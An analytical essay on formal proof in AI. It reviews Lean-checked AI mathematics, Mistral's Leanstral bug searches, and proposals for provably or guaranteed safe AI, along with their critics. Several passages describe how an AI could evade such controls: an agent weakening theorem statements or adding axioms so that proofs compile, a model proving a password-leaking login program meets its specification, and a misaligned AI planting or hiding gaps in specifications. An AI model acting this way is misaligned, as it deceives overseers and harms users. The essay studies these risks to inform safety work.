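By 2026 the leading developers had turned to formal proof on a large scale. About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and Anthropic produced formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. This fits Jiang's prediction, but the prediction is hard to refute, since he gave no date and any developer who adopts formal methods can be said to have found them the easiest route. The essay was also mainly about using formal proof to train models, which is different from checking finished results in Lean. Using it for training has drawn some interest too. Lockhart (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, warns in the announcement for a May 2026 talk, *Why AI Needs Formal Mathematics*, that training models to satisfy automated judges encourages them to look correct, and describes colleagues in the field turning to formal verification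 as a remedy.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that formal checking can be necessary for trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines a day after the release, while still looking forward to explanations of the new ideas. No group of readers could have been that confident so quickly.

The need for formal proof may not be permanent, because mathematicians could eventually write a version that people can check. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, but translating the formal proof back into natural language remains unfinished. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. The certification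 also applies only to the finished proof, so it doesn't show whether Claude needed formal training to find it.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is evidence that models can do research mathematics without formal proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a system built on Gemini that works in natural language. One component writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 Olympiad-level problems. It also answered four open questions from a database of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though most of the open problems it solved were quite elementary.

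Separating the checking from the writing helped the model notice flaws it had missed while writing a solution. This counts against Jiang's suspicion that models might find checking as hard as proving. But the checker still makes mistakes. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and human experts judged just over 82% of those solutions correct.

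Formal search has had similar success with Erdős's problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems in Lean, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest. Together, the two projects show that formal proof is useful but not necessary for finding results at this level. Their totals do not show which approach is better, because they used different models and selections of problems.

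Aletheia's solutions to open problems needed human experts to confirm them, whereas Lean could check the proofs from the formal search, leaving people to judge the statements. Lean can't evaluate a result's novelty or significance, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that for most research results only a few people can do so properly.

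## Does the argument extend to software and to provably safe AI?

A proof assistant can check claims about programs as well as numbers. The program's specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, takes the place of the theorem, and the proof must show that the program meets it. In *Position*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2025) call formal reasoning indispensable for this kind of verification and for AI in mathematics. Wenda Li, one of Jiang's thesis advisors, is a co-author.

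### Leanstral

In March 2026 Jiang's employer, Mistral AI, released Leanstral, an openly available model that writes and repairs Lean code across whole projects. The company retired it in favour of a successor on 30 June, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026). Jiang leads formal reasoning there, but the announcements come from the company and its Leanstral team, so they are not personal statements by him.

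Mistral AI presented the March model as a first step towards coding agents that prove their programs correct against strict specifications. People would state what they want and no longer have to debug machine-written code. A person who relies on a proof has to understand only the specification, while a reviewer has to follow all of the code, just as the CheckMate participants had to follow every line of a model's algebra.

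One of the March demonstrations uses a toy programming language and a one-line program that adds 2 to a variable X. The specification is that if X equals n before the program runs, it equals n + 2 afterwards. Leanstral translated the language from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean and then proved that the program meets the specification. Even this tiny specification has a gap because it covers only X, so a program that added 2 to X and also erased Y would meet it too.

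Mistral AI trained the successor, Leanstral 1.5, on feedback from Lean. In one training environment, the model receives a theorem and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads the compiler's response and tries again until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out. In the other, it edits files, runs commands and looks up what remains to be proved, much as a programmer would. At the end, a modified version of the tool SafeVerify checks the result against a list of target theorems. This check is important because an agent that can edit the files could make them compile by weakening a theorem's statement or adding the claim as an axiom.

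Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam mathematics competition, at about $4 per problem. It had up to eight attempts at each. Its score depended heavily on how long it could work, rising from 44 problems with 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt to 587 with 4 million.

Those are mathematics problems, and most of the training material was mathematics too. The evidence on software is two case studies. In the first, the model worked on a real implementation of AVL trees, a data structure that rebalances after every change so that searches stay fast. It proved that the number of steps needed for insertion and deletion grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. The proof took 2.7 million tokens, but the specification was textbook knowledge. In the second case study, nobody had written a specification.

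### Guessing what the code is for

The second study was an automatic search for bugs in 57 repositories of code in the programming language Rust. The tool Aeneas translated the code into Lean. Leanstral then inferred from the code what the programmers had intended and wrote properties that correct code should have. It made four attempts to prove each property and, if they all failed, four attempts to prove the opposite.

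One bug it found was in varinteger, a library that stores whole numbers compactly. The library uses zigzag coding, which represents positive and negative numbers as non-negative ones, so 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To decode an odd number v, a program computes −(v + 1)/2. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, which is odd and should decode to −2⁶³. But v + 1 is then 2⁶⁴, which does not fit. A test build crashes, while a release build continues with a wrong value. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since only one input out of 2⁶⁴ triggers it.

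The search flagged 47 violated properties. Only 11 pointed to genuine bugs, 5 of which had not been reported on GitHub. Mistral AI does not break down the other 36, but Leanstral most likely misjudged what the programmers intended. For example, a proof that an averaging function fails on an empty list can be valid, but the failure is harmless if the rest of the program never passes the function an empty list. Some of the 36 may also come from differences between the Rust code and its Lean translation.

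Wrong guesses can also hide bugs. If a shop's program adds tax twice to every order, a model given only the code may infer that this is intended. The company does not report how many known bugs the search missed.

These results are useful for a bug search, since a programmer can look through 47 reports. They are much less encouraging for the plan to replace review with proof. The unfaithful translations in Jiang's mathematical experiments could at least be compared with an original. Much software has no such original, so somebody who knows what the code is for has to supply one.

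### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to control powerful AI in the same way. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. An AI may write the code and the proof, but it has no part in writing the proof checker, and people keep control of the specification, with an AI's help. A checker can be very small (the one for the proof system Metamath has about 300 lines), so people could trust a proof that none of them could follow.

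Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed systems to be ordinary programs rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. An AI would write programs that do the same job as a neural network, or extract them from a trained network by analysing its mechanisms. Secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would all require proofs of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

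They believe that no other approach can guarantee control. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. But a model, in the theorem, is any structure that fits the axioms, so a missing proof shows only that the formal description allows a violation. The real machine may be unable to carry it out. It is more worrying that a property can have a proof and still fail in reality because the description left something out.

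*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem more explicitly. Its framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. For a self-driving car, the world model would include other road users and the weather, and the specification would be a set of rules, some of which take priority over others.

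Checked mathematics needs nothing comparable. The Riemann hypothesis has a short, vetted definition, and its truth does not depend on how pedestrians behave.

Harm is much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Both groups therefore suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

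The world model brings a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe in the model for n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the AI then stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, the figure is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The proof is equally valid in both cases. No kernel can check the value of ε, which has to come from observation.

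Where people are involved, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the world model list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person does. The verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe under all of those behaviours. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a planner needs to predict only the results of the few courses of action it might choose, and its knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can read, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong, in a form that people can inspect.

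A proof about software would not reveal a backdoor built into the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. Their plan therefore also calls for proofs about the hardware and for sensors that detect tampering.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work along these lines since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally planned to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies each action before allowing it. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan published in May 2026, the programme's director Ammann (2026) writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has progressed faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training models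 to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

That choice has a good precedent. Formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Writing the proofs for such components has so far taken people a lot of work, which models such as Leanstral could reduce.

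### Where Szegedy and Jiang stand

Christian Szegedy, Jiang's co-author on the 2022 autoformalization paper, openly supports this programme and is a core author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In September 2025, as chief scientist at Morph Labs, he discussed "verifiable superintelligence" on a podcast. The summary in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) contrasts language models' informal reasoning, which is open to error and subversion, with provably correct formal reasoning. It presents formal reasoning as a robust path to AI safety and as a source of training data for models that could surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

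Dalrymple and colleagues, drawing on an earlier paper by Szegedy, describe how such a system might grow. One model translates the mathematical literature into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and each trains on the other's successes. A translated statement counts as correct if the prover can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as its informal original did. Dalrymple and colleagues think such an agent could be fairly safe even at a near-expert level, because it would know only mathematics and computer science and could only add to a library of proofs. Leanstral 1.5 is less confined because it edits files and runs commands.

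Jiang's own links to AI safety are much weaker. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the 2022 paper among the developments they call the foundations of provably safe systems. In September 2024 Omohundro sent Jiang's thesis, without comment, to a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI. Advocates of provable safety thus find Jiang's work useful, but this is not evidence of what he thinks of their proposals.

Jiang seems to have made no fuller public statement on the subject than the phrase "superintelligence safe and aligned by design" in his 2026 speaker biography, Ingeniøren's *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*. The phrase does not commit him to any of the proposals, and "aligned" fits them rather badly. An aligned system has aims that agree with people's, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that protect people whether or not the AI is aligned.

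### The dispute over guarantees

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and is one of the paper's sharpest critics. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he says advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI to argue that it is important. He finds it "risible" to claim that anyone can build world models that are both reliable and informative enough for the purpose, or verify safety properties that matter. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

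In his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he discusses the DNA example and says that deciding whether a sequence is safe would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also argues that anyone who built only tools for writing verified software, and gave up generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors.

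Ammann replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. If the model correctly predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof that the system is safe at any temperature below 50 will hold. This answers the objection that no model is perfect, but it does not show that useful bounds exist where they matter most. A bound of 5,000 degrees would also be correct, but too loose to be of much use in a proof. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct such a bound for human psychology, to prove that an AI will not exploit people's weaknesses, and the temperature example offers little help with that.

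Defenders also deny promising perfect safety. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can include probabilities, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Ammann says that the approach deserves serious investment but would not eliminate every risk from AI.

Omohundro answers the DNA objection more specifically in a comment on the same post. He says a biosafety board could make the biological judgement and list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. That seems achievable, at least for the software, but it is more modest than proposals he had co-written earlier. He denies having proposed software that works out which sequences are safe, yet in 2023 he and Tegmark wrote of design software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an agent that verifies whether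 a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

ARIA's revised plan also moves towards software, where Hatfield-Dodds agrees that verification is useful. Whether this still counts as AI safety depends partly on the definition. One commenter argued that it does, because a hostile state could steal a well-behaved model and use it for other purposes, and AI companies cannot yet prevent that.

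### Proofs and aims

Tegmark and Omohundro stress that a proof can be checked regardless of whether the AI that wrote it is aligned. This lets people use the work of a model they do not trust. But a valid proof is no evidence that the model has good aims, because the kernel that checks it would accept the same proof from a malicious model.

Suppose a company asks an AI for a login program and specifies that nobody may enter without valid credentials. To help thieves, an AI could write a program that sends them every password and still prove that the program meets this specification. The thieves would log in with valid credentials, so the proof would still be correct. The company could add a requirement that passwords stay secret, but the AI could still do harm in any other way the specification left open.

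If a specification ruled out every kind of harm, the AI's aims would not matter. But people are unlikely to write such a specification without help. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different results. An AI with bad aims could propose a specification with a gap it meant to exploit, or choose not to report a gap it had noticed. Its aims would then matter again, because the specification is the one part that no kernel can check.

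Ammann recognises this difficulty. She writes that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine both. Her plan does not require blind trust in AI agents, but she expects that how much they can help will still depend on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the programme's open questions is whether to assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".
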